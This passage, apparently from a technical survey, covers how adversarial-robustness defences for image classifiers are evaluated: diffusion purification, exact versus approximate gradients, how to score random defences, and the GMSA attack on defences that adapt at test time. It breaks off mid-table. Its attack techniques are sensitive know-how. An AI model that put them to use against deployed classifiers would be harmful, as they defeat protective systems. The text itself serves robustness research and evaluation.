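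Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD for 100 steps on every picture, with three losses, and kept the altered versions with a high loss even if the TRADES network still labelled them correctly. Kang's defence scored 52.2% on these, slightly less than the static model. Pictures that don't quite fool the TRADES network can fool the defence, since a purifier or an added layer may change a borderline picture enough for it to be mislabelled.

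The same mistake affected at least two more of the nine:

- One model with Wu's defence scored 69.2% on AutoAttack's default output and 65.9% on full-strength perturbations.
- For Mao's defence, the corresponding figures were 67.0% and 63.9%. The original paper already contained a clue, because AutoAttack had left higher accuracy (67.79%) than a plain 50-step PGD attack (64.64%).

A tester can check for the trap in a minute by counting how many of the transferred pictures are identical to the originals.

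### Diffusion models as purifiers

Most research on purification now uses diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known defence of this kind, DiffPure. It first mixes the picture x with random noise:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

It then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. With DiffPure's CIFAR-10 settings, α is about 0.9, and the noise typically changes a colour value by about 40 steps, far more than the 8 allowed to the attacker. More noise would hide the perturbation better but also erase details that the classifier needs.

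DiffPure does not require a specially trained classifier or assume a particular kind of attack. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack with 20 EOT samples, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra data.

The gradient was the weak point. Ordinary software computes it by storing every intermediate result of the forward pass, and for a long purification these don't fit in memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the *adjoint method*, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

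Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a *surrogate process*, which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps so that the attacker can compute its gradient directly. The attacker uses this shorter process to design the perturbation, then tests it on the full defence. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients.

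AutoAttack left 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 percentage points more than PGD with EOT did, so Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for these defences. Part of the gap may come from the flaw in AutoAttack's "rand" version, which accepts a candidate adversarial example even if it was misclassified only once, by chance.

BPDA did worse still, leaving 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. JPEG compression and blurring barely alter a picture, so "no change" approximates them well. A diffusion purifier substantially changes even clean pictures, so the approximation no longer fits.

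BPDA can also hide the effect of a bad design choice. GDMP, another diffusion defence, steers the purified picture towards the input so that it keeps its content. Lee and Kim tested it without this guidance and with two versions of it:

| Guidance | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| squared difference | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| structural similarity | 74.02% | 6.88% |

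The guidance seems harmless in tests with BPDA, but it removes most of the defence's robustness to attacks that use better gradients, presumably because it also steers the result towards the attacker's changes.

They also used direct gradients to lower the robust accuracy of Kang's defence to 49.28%, so even the 52.2% from the transfer attack was too high. They found that purification made adversarially trained classifiers less robust. One network scored 69.03% on its own, 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier and 52.97% behind a purifier with more noise. Nie and colleagues, using adjoint gradients, had found that combining purification with adversarial training helped.

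### Exact gradients, and mistakes in computing them

Attackers no longer need to approximate the gradient. *Gradient checkpointing* saves only the picture after each denoising step. The program then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time from the saved picture, taking that step's gradient and discarding the rest. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* that this keeps memory use constant and roughly doubles the running time. With the standard method, their attack on one defence ran out of memory after 150 steps.

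*ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure using gradient checkpointing, 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples. The attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy with a larger classifier to 45.83%. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% for DiffPure with that classifier, and Lee and Kim had reported 51.13%.

The code for this is easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report problems in all the earlier implementations they examined. Rounding sometimes gave the recomputed steps slightly different time values from the originals. Some programs averaged over too few random runs, which made the gradients noisy. Others left out part of the gradient in guided defences, where the input affects the result both directly and through the guidance.

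That last omission inflated the reported accuracy of MimicDiffusion, a defence that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker needs a gradient of a gradient, which standard software does not compute by default. The original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient and reported 92.67% accuracy. With the missing part restored, accuracy was 25.78% when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.73% when one wrong answer among the 128 counted as a successful attack.

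Du and colleagues found a similarly large drop in accuracy in an older purifier that takes 1,500 random steps guided by an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural a picture looks. Its published accuracy under BPDA was 54.90%. When they retrained it with smooth activation functions, it kept 49.8% accuracy under BPDA but only 6.08% with exact gradients. They did not use exact gradients on the original version, so the fairest comparison is between 49.8% and 6.08%.

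### Scoring a defence that gives different answers

DiffPure relies heavily on randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced its random denoising with a nearly deterministic version, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* gave the attacker the defence's random numbers and concluded that such defences mostly evade the attack's direction and do little to remove the perturbation. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also suggest that purification rarely restores the original picture and more often smooths or redirects the attacker's changes.

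The measured accuracy therefore depends on how many times the tester runs the defence on each attacked picture, and on what counts as a failure. Suppose the defence mislabels a picture in 10% of runs. If the tester runs the defence once, the picture has a 90% chance of counting as correct. If the tester runs it ten times and counts any mistake as a failure, the chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the defence takes a majority vote over the ten runs, the picture almost always counts as correct.

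Early evaluations mostly used one run. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected that an attacker may be able to submit the same picture again, and introduced the rule that any mistake counts as a failure. They usually allowed ten tries, assuming that a system such as a login would then block the user. Kassis and colleagues point out that a spam filter may allow any number of tries. With their corrected gradients, DiffPure scored 17.19% under the ten-try rule and 39.45% by majority vote.

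Du and colleagues think that stopping at the first broken run overstates the attack's strength. They save the final attacked picture, purify it 50 more times and classify it by the average output, which leaves DiffPure with 42.75% accuracy. They also re-scored pictures from *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack designed for diffusion purifiers, and found that DiffPure kept 61.57% accuracy, compared with the 46.88% that *DiffAttack* had reported.

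Repeated runs also make the measured accuracy less noisy. In three trials on the same 60 pictures, DiffPure's accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one run per picture, and from 55% to 58% with 50 runs.

| DiffPure on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Gradients | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | one run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | one run | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | one run | 48.05% |
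| Du and colleagues | exact | one run | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | exact | average of 50 | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | majority of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact | any mistake in 10 | 17.19% |

These tests used between 256 and 512 pictures and did not all use the same attack or classifier, so differences of a few points mean little. The three later one-run figures agree well, which suggests that better gradients account for the fall from about 70% to the mid-forties. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the threat model, because a defence is much weaker against an attacker with unlimited tries than against one with a single try. Researchers should state which attacker they assume.

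Better gradients also made some specialised attacks unnecessary. DiffHammer argued that averaging gradients over all random runs misdirects the attack, and that it should concentrate on the vulnerable runs. When Kassis and colleagues ran DiffHammer with corrected gradients, it beat the standard attack against DiffPure by three images out of 256 under majority voting, but did clearly worse than the standard attack against GDMP.

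Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, producing smooth distortions that survive the added noise. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. The attack limits LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, instead of using the 8/255 limit, so the result falls under a different threat model and does not belong in the table above.

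### How defenders have responded

Majority voting is the simplest response, and it helps against attackers who can change each colour value only up to a fixed limit. But it also multiplies the running time of a method that Nie and colleagues already considered too slow for real-time use.

Another response is to train the purifier against attacks. *ADBM* trains a diffusion model to turn attacked pictures back into clean ones, while *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* adds adversarial perturbations to the diffusion model's training. Both methods lose some of purification's original appeal, which was that the defender didn't have to know the attack in advance.

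Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, keep the ordinary diffusion model but use it to adjust the picture repeatedly towards a target that combines heavily and lightly denoised versions of the picture. They report 88.27% accuracy under PGD with EOT for the basic two-version form, far above any figure for DiffPure. However, that attack ran for only 20 steps and approximated the gradient through the adjustment loop with a single step. When they ran AutoAttack through the full process, accuracy dropped to 71.09%.

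A variant that includes a learned model of adversarial perturbations did better, scoring 86.91% in the first test and 87.50% in the second. The second test used only 128 pictures, so the standard error is about 3 points. It also used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found much weaker than PGD with EOT against purifiers. Wesego and Rooshenas themselves warn that attacks that differentiate such loops incorrectly can severely inflate the result. A PGD attack with exact gradients, 200 steps and repeated scoring would be a more convincing test of the 87.50%.

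Other recent papers vary in how they test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples. *NADD* (2026) still uses the surrogate process and calls it the most precise approximation available, although exact gradients had been feasible for at least two years.

### A working order for these defences

Croce and colleagues end their study with six recommendations, which also make a sensible order of work:

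1. Transfer attacks from the static model, and from other models such as those in the RobustBench collection. Pass on the highest-loss perturbation for every picture, including those that did not fool the source.
2. Run black-box attacks, such as Square Attack and RayS, on both the defence and the static model. The defence should do better than the static model under each attack.
3. Attack the complete defence with white-box gradients, using APGD with several losses and restarts. For a diffusion purifier, this now means checkpointing, and PGD with EOT is a better choice than AutoAttack.
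4. If the gradients are missing or vanish, combine APGD with BPDA. Try several stand-ins, including the average over intermediate pictures that broke Shi's defence.
5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random numbers at each attack step. Fixing them can show how much of the robustness comes from chance. Mao's defence, for example, scored 58.4% with randomness and 56.4% without it. Report how many runs each score uses and what counts as a failure.
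6. Write an attack for this particular defence, and check that it beats the generic ones. Mao and Hwang had both tried adaptive attacks that did no better than simple transfer, which should have told them that their attacks needed more work.

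## How GMSA attacks a model that learns from the test batch

An attacker can compute exact gradients through a purifier and the fixed classifier behind it, but a transductive defence trains its final model only after the attacker has submitted the images. GMSA works around this by running the defence on trial batches.

### The game in symbols

Chen and colleagues express the game in symbols. The defender may use a labelled training set D to train a base model F. The attacker, who knows the correct labels, turns a batch U of clean test pictures into a perturbed batch U′. The defender then runs a learning procedure Γ on the unlabelled U′, which gives the final model

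F* = Γ(F, D, U′)

The referee scores F* only on U′, so F* need not work on any other pictures.

A toy version of the game has only three possible attack sets, U1, U2 and U3, and two models that the defender can end up with, A and B:

| Attack set | Error rate on A | Error rate on B | Model learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | B |
| U2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | A |
| U3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | A or B |

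U1 is very effective against model A, but a defender who trains on U1 gets model B, which mislabels only 10% of U1. The attacker's best choice is U3, which has an error rate of 60% whichever model the training produces.

A static defender would have to settle on A or B beforehand, and the attacker could then reach 0.9 with U1 or U2. Moving second is worth 0.3 to the defender here. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, the first version of the GMSA paper, prove that moving second never hurts a defender who picks the best model:

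max over U′ of [ min over F of L(F, U′) ] ≤ min over F of [ max over U′ of L(F, U′) ]

In the left side, the defender chooses the model after seeing the batch, and in the right side, before seeing it. The left side overstates what the defender can do, because finding the best model for a batch requires the correct labels. If the models are flexible enough, every batch has a model that fits it perfectly, so the left side is zero even if a defender without labels could not find that model.

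The same paper therefore constructs a problem in which a real algorithm gains from moving second. The data form two overlapping clouds, one for each label, with too few training points to learn a robust classifier. Any static model gets nearly half of the attacked points wrong. The transductive defender receives one attacked point and makes two versions of a rough classifier, one that clearly labels the point positive and another that clearly labels it negative. It keeps the version that does better on held-out training data, and is almost always right. This proves that transductive defences can work in principle, but the proof covers linear classifiers on artificial data, so it shows little about image networks.

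### Randomness, memory and the order of batches

Three details of the game affect how strong a defence looks.

The first is *private randomness*, the random numbers that the defender draws after the attacker has acted. A learning procedure often starts from random parameters, and adversarial training starts each of its inner attacks from a random point. An attacker who knew these numbers could compute which model any batch would produce, but would still not have a gradient. Chen and colleagues give randomised smoothing as an example of why this secrecy matters. This method adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the model's most common answer. If the defender uses only a few copies and always the same noise, an attacker can easily break it.

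Some defenders, such as RMC, carry an adapted model over from one round to the next. Chen and colleagues call the game *state-leaking* if the attacker can see the stored models and data between rounds, and *non-leaking* otherwise. In a non-leaking game the attacker can simulate the earlier rounds, but won't get exactly the same model because the defender's randomness is private. DENT goes back to its original model for every batch, so it has no stored state to leak and the attacker repeats the one-round attack.

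RMC's designers had tested it with PGD-skip, which runs PGD on the model left over from the previous round. This attacker sees a leaked state but ignores how RMC will adapt next, so Chen and colleagues do not count PGD-skip as adaptive. Their own experiments use the non-leaking game, which is harder for the attacker.

The remaining choice is the order in which the pictures arrive. The attacker has to pass the batches on as they come in a *naturally ordered* game, but can first collect a large number of pictures and rearrange them in an *adversarially ordered* one. Against DENT, which takes 128 pictures at a time, Chen and colleagues attacked up to 256 pictures and sorted them by label before sending them, so that each batch contained only about half of the ten classes.

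DENT is vulnerable to this because its training objective has one term that favours confident predictions on each picture and another that favours predictions spread evenly over the labels across the batch. When half of the classes are missing, the second term presumably pushes some pictures into the missing classes. Sorting brought DENT's robust accuracy below that of the static models it was built on. Earlier work and the main GMSA experiments considered only the natural order, which favours the defender.

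### Why the attack is a bilevel problem

Against a static model, the attacker maximises the loss of a network that stays put. Here the attacker wants

max over allowed U′ of L(F*, U′), where F* minimises L_d(F, D, U′)

L is the attacker's loss and L_d is the loss that the defender minimises in training. This is a *bilevel* problem, an optimisation that contains another optimisation. The attacker has to run the defender's whole learning procedure to evaluate a single candidate batch.

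Chen and colleagues identify three difficulties.

**The learning step has no usable gradient.** Changing U′ affects the loss in two ways. It changes the pictures that the final model has to classify, and it changes the model:

total slope = slope with the model held fixed + (slope with respect to the model) × (change in the model caused by the change in U′)

Ordinary PGD computes only the first term. The second requires differentiating through the entire training run. BPDA would need a simple substitute for that run, but Chen and colleagues consider learning far too complex for one. They also looked at neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates the training of very wide networks with a formula, but found no version that covers learning from unlabelled test data.

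**The attack batch also changes the model it has to fool.** An attacker can easily find a batch that fools a given model, but once the attacker submits it, the defender learns a different model from it. In the toy game, batch U1 fools model A, but the defender learns model B from U1.

**The resulting model may be random.** With private randomness, which U3 uses, the same batch can lead to many different models, so fooling one of them is not enough. EOT deals with a random defence by averaging over many draws, but here every draw requires a training run.

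The second term does not always matter much. *Test-time adaptation* methods adjust a model slightly to each incoming batch, usually to cope with blur or bad weather rather than an attacker. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) studies an attacker who controls a few pictures in the batch and wants the model to mislabel others. With 20 malicious pictures, a tenth of the batch, the attack on one such method succeeded 45.73% of the time when it skipped the inner optimisation and 44.40% when it included it, which took about ten times as long. *MedBN* (2024), which proposes a defence against such attackers, also says that an exact solution requires a lot of computation. These methods change the model only a little per batch, so the result probably does not extend to a defence that trains a new network from scratch. The threat model also differs, because GMSA's attacker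 may alter every picture and the referee scores those same pictures.

### The Fixed Point Attack

Chen and colleagues first tried a simple method adapted from earlier work on bilevel problems, the *Fixed Point Attack*, or FPA. It alternates between the two players:

1. Attack the current model with PGD to get a perturbed batch.
2. Run the defender's learning procedure on that batch to get the next model.
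3. Repeat, and in the end return the batch that did best against the model learned from it.

The attacker hopes that the process converges, so that the batch that fools the current model also fools the next one. If FPA stops after the first attack, it is just a transfer attack from the base model.

In the toy game, FPA never settles on a batch. Suppose the base model is A. FPA picks U1, which has an error rate of 0.9 on A. Training on U1 gives B, where U1's error rate is only 0.1. FPA then attacks B and picks U2, which has an error rate of 0.9 on B, but training on U2 gives A again, where U2's error rate is 0.1. FPA keeps alternating between U1 and U2. It never tries U3, because U3 is never the best batch against a single model. A tester who relied on FPA would report a robust accuracy of 90%, when U3 would have reduced it to 40%.

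Some defenders still test mostly with transferred examples. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, which makes test-time adaptation more robust by combining predictions on randomly altered copies of each picture. The main tests use transferred PGD examples, with transferred AutoAttack examples as a further check. The paper also tries an attack that averages gradients over SAFER's random copies, but it limits its robustness claims to transfer attacks and calls a fully adaptive attacker an open challenge.

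### GMSA line by line

GMSA relies on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between similar networks. Chen and colleagues reason that a good attack set should fool the model learned from it and also the models learned from similar batches. That gives a new objective:

max over U′ of [ min over batches Ū close to U′ of L(Γ(Ū), U′) ]

They call the collection of models Γ(Ū) a *model space*. Attacking this space looks harder than solving the original problem, but the attacker no longer has to use the same batch to train a model and to attack it, which is what caused the difficulty. The attacker can train some models first and then attack them as fixed networks.

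GMSA is a simple, greedy way of doing this. Its model space consists of every model it has produced so far. It starts from the learning procedure Γ, the clean labelled test batch, a starting model F₀ (normally the base model) and a number T. For i = 0, 1, …, T:

1. Use PGD to find the batch Vᵢ with the highest combined loss on all the models F₀, …, Fᵢ. The perturbation budget always counts from the clean pictures, so changes do not add up over the iterations.
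2. Remove the labels and run the learning procedure on Vᵢ to get a new model, Fᵢ₊₁.
3. Record the loss of Fᵢ₊₁ on Vᵢ.

GMSA returns the batch with the highest recorded loss. FPA differs only in the first step, where it attacks the latest model alone.

There are two ways to combine the losses. GMSA-AVG takes the average:

L_AVG = (1 / (i + 1)) × [ L(F₀, V) + … + L(Fᵢ, V) ]

GMSA-MIN takes the smallest, so PGD always works on the model that the batch currently fools least:

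L_MIN = the smallest of L(F₀, V), …, L(Fᵢ, V)

This is GMSA-AVG in the toy game, with error rates as the loss. Where training on U3 could give either model, the table assumes that it gives A in iteration 1:

| Iteration | Models so far | Average for U1 | Average for U2 | Average for U3 | Choice | New model | Error on new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | U1 | B | 0.1 |
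| 1 | A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | U3 | A | 0.6 |
| 2 | A, B, A | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.60 | U1 | B | 0.1 |
| 3 | A, B, A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | U3 | A or B | 0.6 |

The first iteration is the same as in FPA. Once both models are in the collection, U3 has the highest average, and GMSA reaches 0.6, the best possible result in this game. In iteration 2, A counts twice, which shifts the average back towards U1. GMSA still returns U3, because the final selection uses the last column. GMSA-MIN chooses U3 from iteration 1 onwards, since U1 and U2 each have a minimum of 0.1.

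GMSA-AVG can also make the better choice. Suppose a fourth set had error rates of 0.9 on A and 0.5 on B, and training on it gave either model with equal probability. Its expected error rate would be 0.7, higher than that of U3, and GMSA-AVG would choose it when the collection holds A and B once each. GMSA-MIN would still choose U3, because U3's lowest error rate is 0.6 and the fourth set's is 0.5. A tester can't tell in advance which version will do better. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, ran both on transductive defences and reported the stronger result.

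The selection step is the only place where GMSA accounts for how a batch changes the model learned from it. This step tests each batch on a model that GMSA did not use to construct that batch, so it fairly simulates the real game between attacker and defender. But it uses only one training run per batch and picks the highest of several noisy scores, so the winning score tends to be a little too high. The reported figure should come from the real game, in which the defender trains again with new random numbers. Chen and colleagues kept the attacker's and the defender's randomness separate in all their experiments.

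### What an attack costs

With T = 9, the setting in most of the experiments, there are ten iterations and therefore ten simulated runs of the defence. How expensive that is depends on the defence:

- DANN, a method for adapting networks to new kinds of data that Chen and colleagues tried as a defence, trains a new network on the training set and the test batch together. Each run makes 100 passes through the data, so the rehearsals take 1,000 passes.
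- RMC retrains its model for every picture on the 1,024 most similar examples in a large stored set. Ten runs for each of 1,000 test pictures come to 10,000 small retrainings.
- DENT makes only six small adjustments per batch, so rerunning it is cheap.

The attacks themselves also grow, because every iteration adds a model. At each PGD step, GMSA-AVG needs one gradient from each model. Chen and colleagues computed these one after another and added them up, since the graphics card might not have enough memory for all the models at once. GMSA-MIN needed more steps to make progress against several models, so they multiplied its number of steps by the number of models. For ten iterations with a basic length of 100 steps, as in the DANN tests on CIFAR-10, that works out as follows:

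| Attack | Simulated runs of the defence | Gradients per picture |
|---|---|---|
| FPA | 10 | 1,000 |
| GMSA-AVG | 10 | 5,500 |
| GMSA-MIN | 10 | up to 38,500 |

The figure for GMSA-AVG is 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 5,500, and for GMSA-MIN it is 100 × (1² + 2² + … + 10²) = 38,500. For comparison, AutoAttack takes at most 1,900 gradient steps per picture.

For DENT, Chen and colleagues set T to 2 and searched more thoroughly in each iteration instead. Because DENT raises the network's confidence, an attacker wants pictures that the network misclassifies by a wide margin. In each iteration they ran PGD 14 times per picture, five times towards any wrong label and once towards each of the nine wrong labels. They kept the version for which the network gave the highest probability to a wrong label. Three iterations of GMSA-AVG require 8,400 gradients per picture.

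A tester with less computing power can start with a small T and raise it until the robust accuracy stops falling, as with the number of steps in PGD.

### What GMSA assumes and what it can miss

GMSA assumes that the attacker knows the learning procedure, the training data and the correct labels, and has the resources to rerun the defence. These are normal assumptions for a white-box test. GMSA also depends on transfer, because the attacker has no access to the real model. If batches that fool the simulated models don't fool the real one, GMSA fails even when the defence has weaknesses.

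*Transductive adversarial training* shows that this can happen. The defender retrains the network adversarially from scratch, with new random numbers, each time a batch arrives. Chen and colleagues built the model space from ten networks trained with independent randomness. Batches that fooled these ten transferred rather poorly to the next network trained, and the defence kept more robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. GMSA alone cannot show whether the extra robustness is real or whether ten models are too few to represent what the procedure can produce.

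GMSA also doesn't guarantee finding the best batch, even with unlimited time. Suppose the toy game included a set U5 with an error rate of only 0.05 on A and on B, but training on U5 ruined the network and gave a third model, C, which mislabels 95% of U5. U5 would be the attacker's best move by far, but GMSA would never choose it, because it looks for pictures that fool the models it has already seen and U5 rarely fools either. FPA would miss it for the same reason. Chen and colleagues accept that such "brittle" sets may exist, but argue that any algorithm would struggle to find them. That is plausible for a search that doesn't use gradients through the learning step, but an attacker who understands a particular defence might be able to construct one by hand.

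The algorithm also differs from the formal objective, which requires models learned from batches close to the attack set. GMSA uses whatever models its earlier iterations produced, however far apart the batches were. Chen and colleagues call GMSA the simplest possible instance of the idea.

Finally, GMSA is a framework that needs a suitable loss. Palumbo and colleagues tested it against a defence that may refuse to label a picture. They found that GMSA with the ordinary cross-entropy loss did worse than transferred AutoAttack examples, and that it became the strongest attack only with a loss written for that defence. A tester should therefore also run the transfer attacks, which need less compute, and report the lowest result.

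## What the experiments comparing AutoAttack with GMSA show

Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack and GMSA on four transductive defences. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures still classified correctly at a budget of 8/255. The second column gives the corresponding static model's score under AutoAttack.

| Defence | Static model | AutoAttack | PGD | Fixed Point Attack | GMSA-AVG | GMSA-MIN |
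|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, standard model | 0.0 | 94.2 | 97.6 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| RMC, adversarially trained model | 44.3 | 77.9 | 71.7 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 39.6 |
| DENT, adversarially trained model | 58.0 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| DANN | 0.00 | 66.61 | 60.54 | 53.98 | 5.53 | 8.56 |
| Transductive adversarial training | 45.29 | 72.12 | 59.05 | 58.64 | 54.12 | 57.77 |

The AutoAttack and PGD columns show transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues ran both on a static model and gave the resulting pictures to the defence. The Fixed Point Attack and GMSA instead simulate the defence's learning procedure. A large gap between AutoAttack and GMSA may therefore come from this simulation rather than from GMSA's method of attacking many models at once. The Fixed Point Attack helps to separate the two effects, because it also simulates the defence but attacks only the latest model.

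The RMC and DENT tests used 1,000 pictures, so differences of a point or so in those rows mean little.

### RMC

RMC (runtime masking and cleansing) keeps a store of labelled pictures, which for CIFAR-10 holds the 50,000 training pictures and 200,000 adversarial examples. When a test picture arrives, RMC finds the 1,024 stored pictures whose features in the network's second-to-last layer are most similar to those of the test picture. It trains the network on these pictures and then classifies the test picture.

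On a standard model, RMC appeared to work almost perfectly against AutoAttack. The static model got every attacked picture wrong, and with RMC it got 94.2% right. But RMC scored only 93.1% on clean pictures, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. RMC also got 97.6% of the PGD pictures right, so it found them easier than the originals. The stored adversarial examples probably carry similar perturbations together with the correct labels, so a perturbation computed on the base model helps RMC recognise the class.

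When the attacker simulated RMC's retraining, accuracy fell to 8.0%. The Fixed Point Attack was nearly as effective, lowering it to 8.5%. On the adversarially trained model, it was only 1.2 points behind GMSA-MIN and did better than GMSA-AVG. The MNIST results follow the same pattern. So almost all of the improvement over AutoAttack comes from simulating the defence. Presumably, a small change to a picture leaves most of its 1,024 neighbours the same, so the retrained model hardly changes and a picture that fools one version usually fools the next.

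RMC made the adversarially trained model more accurate on clean pictures (90.9% instead of 83.2%) but less robust (39.6% instead of 44.3%). Chen and colleagues repeated this experiment five times with different random seeds. The static model averaged 43.6% and RMC 38.5% under GMSA-AVG, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.1 points, so the loss of robustness is probably real. GMSA-MIN had been the stronger attack in the single run but was slightly weaker in the repeated runs, where RMC averaged 39.0% against it.

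### DENT

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, argued that a defence should have the last move. Their defence, DENT (defensive entropy minimisation), adjusts the network after the attacker has submitted the pictures. It tries to lower the *entropy* of the predictions:

H = − Σ p_c · log p_c, summed over the labels c

Entropy is high when the network spreads probability evenly across labels. With two labels at 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.67, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33. DENT lowers the entropy without access to the correct label, so it tends to strengthen whichever label is already ahead. This may correct the label of a picture that is only just on the wrong side of a decision boundary, but it is unlikely to help with one that the network confidently mislabels.

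DENT changes only the scale and shift parameters in the network's normalisation layers. In the strongest version, each picture gets its own set of these parameters. Wang and colleagues reported that this version raised the accuracy of Carmon's network under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 82.3%. They also argued that DENT does not mask gradients, because its updates are deterministic and cause no numerical instability.

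Chen and colleagues tested the same version on seven adversarially trained networks. Here they also include AutoAttack run directly on the adapting network, as Wang and colleagues had done. These are four of the seven:

| Base network | Static | AutoAttack, direct | AutoAttack, transferred | PGD, transferred | Better GMSA variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Xia and Wang | 58.0 | 78.8 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 59.6 |
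| Carmon et al. | 57.3 | 80.1 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Wong et al. | 42.4 | 69.7 | 48.9 | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| Ding et al. | 39.7 | 62.8 | 44.8 | 39.9 | 39.1 |

The direct attack did much worse than the transfer attack on all seven networks, a clear sign that it was failing. The cause may be the same one that protected Alfarra's purifier, since DENT also raises the network's confidence and so flattens the loss. Square Attack would not have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues report results for each of AutoAttack's four attacks on two networks with a simpler version of DENT, and Square Attack lowered accuracy by at most a further 0.1 points after the other three.

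Like GMSA, the transferred PGD attack was designed to produce a confident mistake, but it was computed on the static network. The probability of a wrong label is hard to maximise directly, so Chen and colleagues maximised the gap between a wrong label's logit and the correct label's logit.

This was enough to remove most of DENT's apparent benefit. On six of the seven networks, PGD was at least as strong as the better GMSA variant. On the seventh, by Ding and colleagues, GMSA broke eight more of the 1,000 pictures than PGD did. The DENT experiments show that AutoAttack greatly overestimated DENT's robustness, but they give almost no evidence that GMSA is a stronger attack than well-chosen PGD.

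Under the strongest attack on each network, DENT's score ranged from 0.6 points below the static model's to 2.4 points above it. When the attacker could sort the pictures by label before sending them, DENT scored 2.5 to 7.7 points lower than the static model. PGD again came within 1.2 points of the best GMSA result on every network.

### Unchanged pictures in the AutoAttack results

AutoAttack is normally at least as strong as plain PGD on a static model, yet in four of the five rows of the first table its pictures did less damage after transfer than PGD's. Part of the reason may be the clean-image trap that Croce and colleagues found, in which AutoAttack returns the original picture whenever it fails. Chen and colleagues used the standard version of AutoAttack and don't mention changing its output. They also don't report how many pictures it returned unchanged, so what follows is inferred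 from their accuracy figures.

In the test of DENT on the network by Wu, Xia and Wang, the static network labelled 857 of the 1,000 clean pictures correctly, and AutoAttack failed on 580 of those. With the default output, only the other 277 would carry a perturbation. AutoAttack also stops as soon as the label changes, so the static network may have only just mislabelled many of those 277, and DENT could restore the correct labels. The gap between AutoAttack and PGD is 49 pictures, and either effect could account for much of it. Repeating the transfer with a full-strength perturbation on every picture would show how much.

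By the same arithmetic, unchanged pictures can explain only part of transductive adversarial training's score of 72.12%. AutoAttack failed on 45.29% of the pictures, and the static network had already mislabelled another 12.31%, so 57.6% would be unchanged. Even if the defence labelled all of those correctly, at least 14.5 points of its score must come from altered pictures, which means it labelled at least about a third of the altered pictures correctly.

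Pictures that AutoAttack returned unchanged explain almost none of RMC's fall from 94.2% to 8.0% on a standard model. AutoAttack broke every picture that the static model had classified correctly, so it would have returned unchanged only the 5.7% that were already wrong. The Fixed Point Attack's result suggests that RMC's retraining caused the fall.

### DANN

The clearest evidence for GMSA's own method comes from DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), which has three parts:

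- an encoder, which turns a picture into a set of features;
- a predictor, which uses the features to choose a label;
- a discriminator, which uses the features to guess whether the picture came from the training set or the test batch.

The encoder learns to help the predictor and mislead the discriminator. If it succeeds, the features of attacked test pictures resemble those of clean training pictures, and the perturbation should have less effect.

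Under AutoAttack, DANN kept 66.61% accuracy, compared with 39.49% for an adversarially trained static network in the same experiment. The Fixed Point Attack reduced DANN's accuracy to 53.98%, so a tester who simulated the defence but attacked only the latest model would still have preferred DANN. GMSA-AVG reduced it to 5.53%. Both attacks simulated the training ten times, and the 48-point difference comes from GMSA-AVG attacking all the earlier models together. Each new DANN presumably learns to resist the perturbations in its own batch but remains vulnerable to others, much like the models in the toy game where the Fixed Point Attack alternates between two batches.

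On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the two GMSA variants gave very different answers:

| Attack on DANN, MNIST | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.59% |
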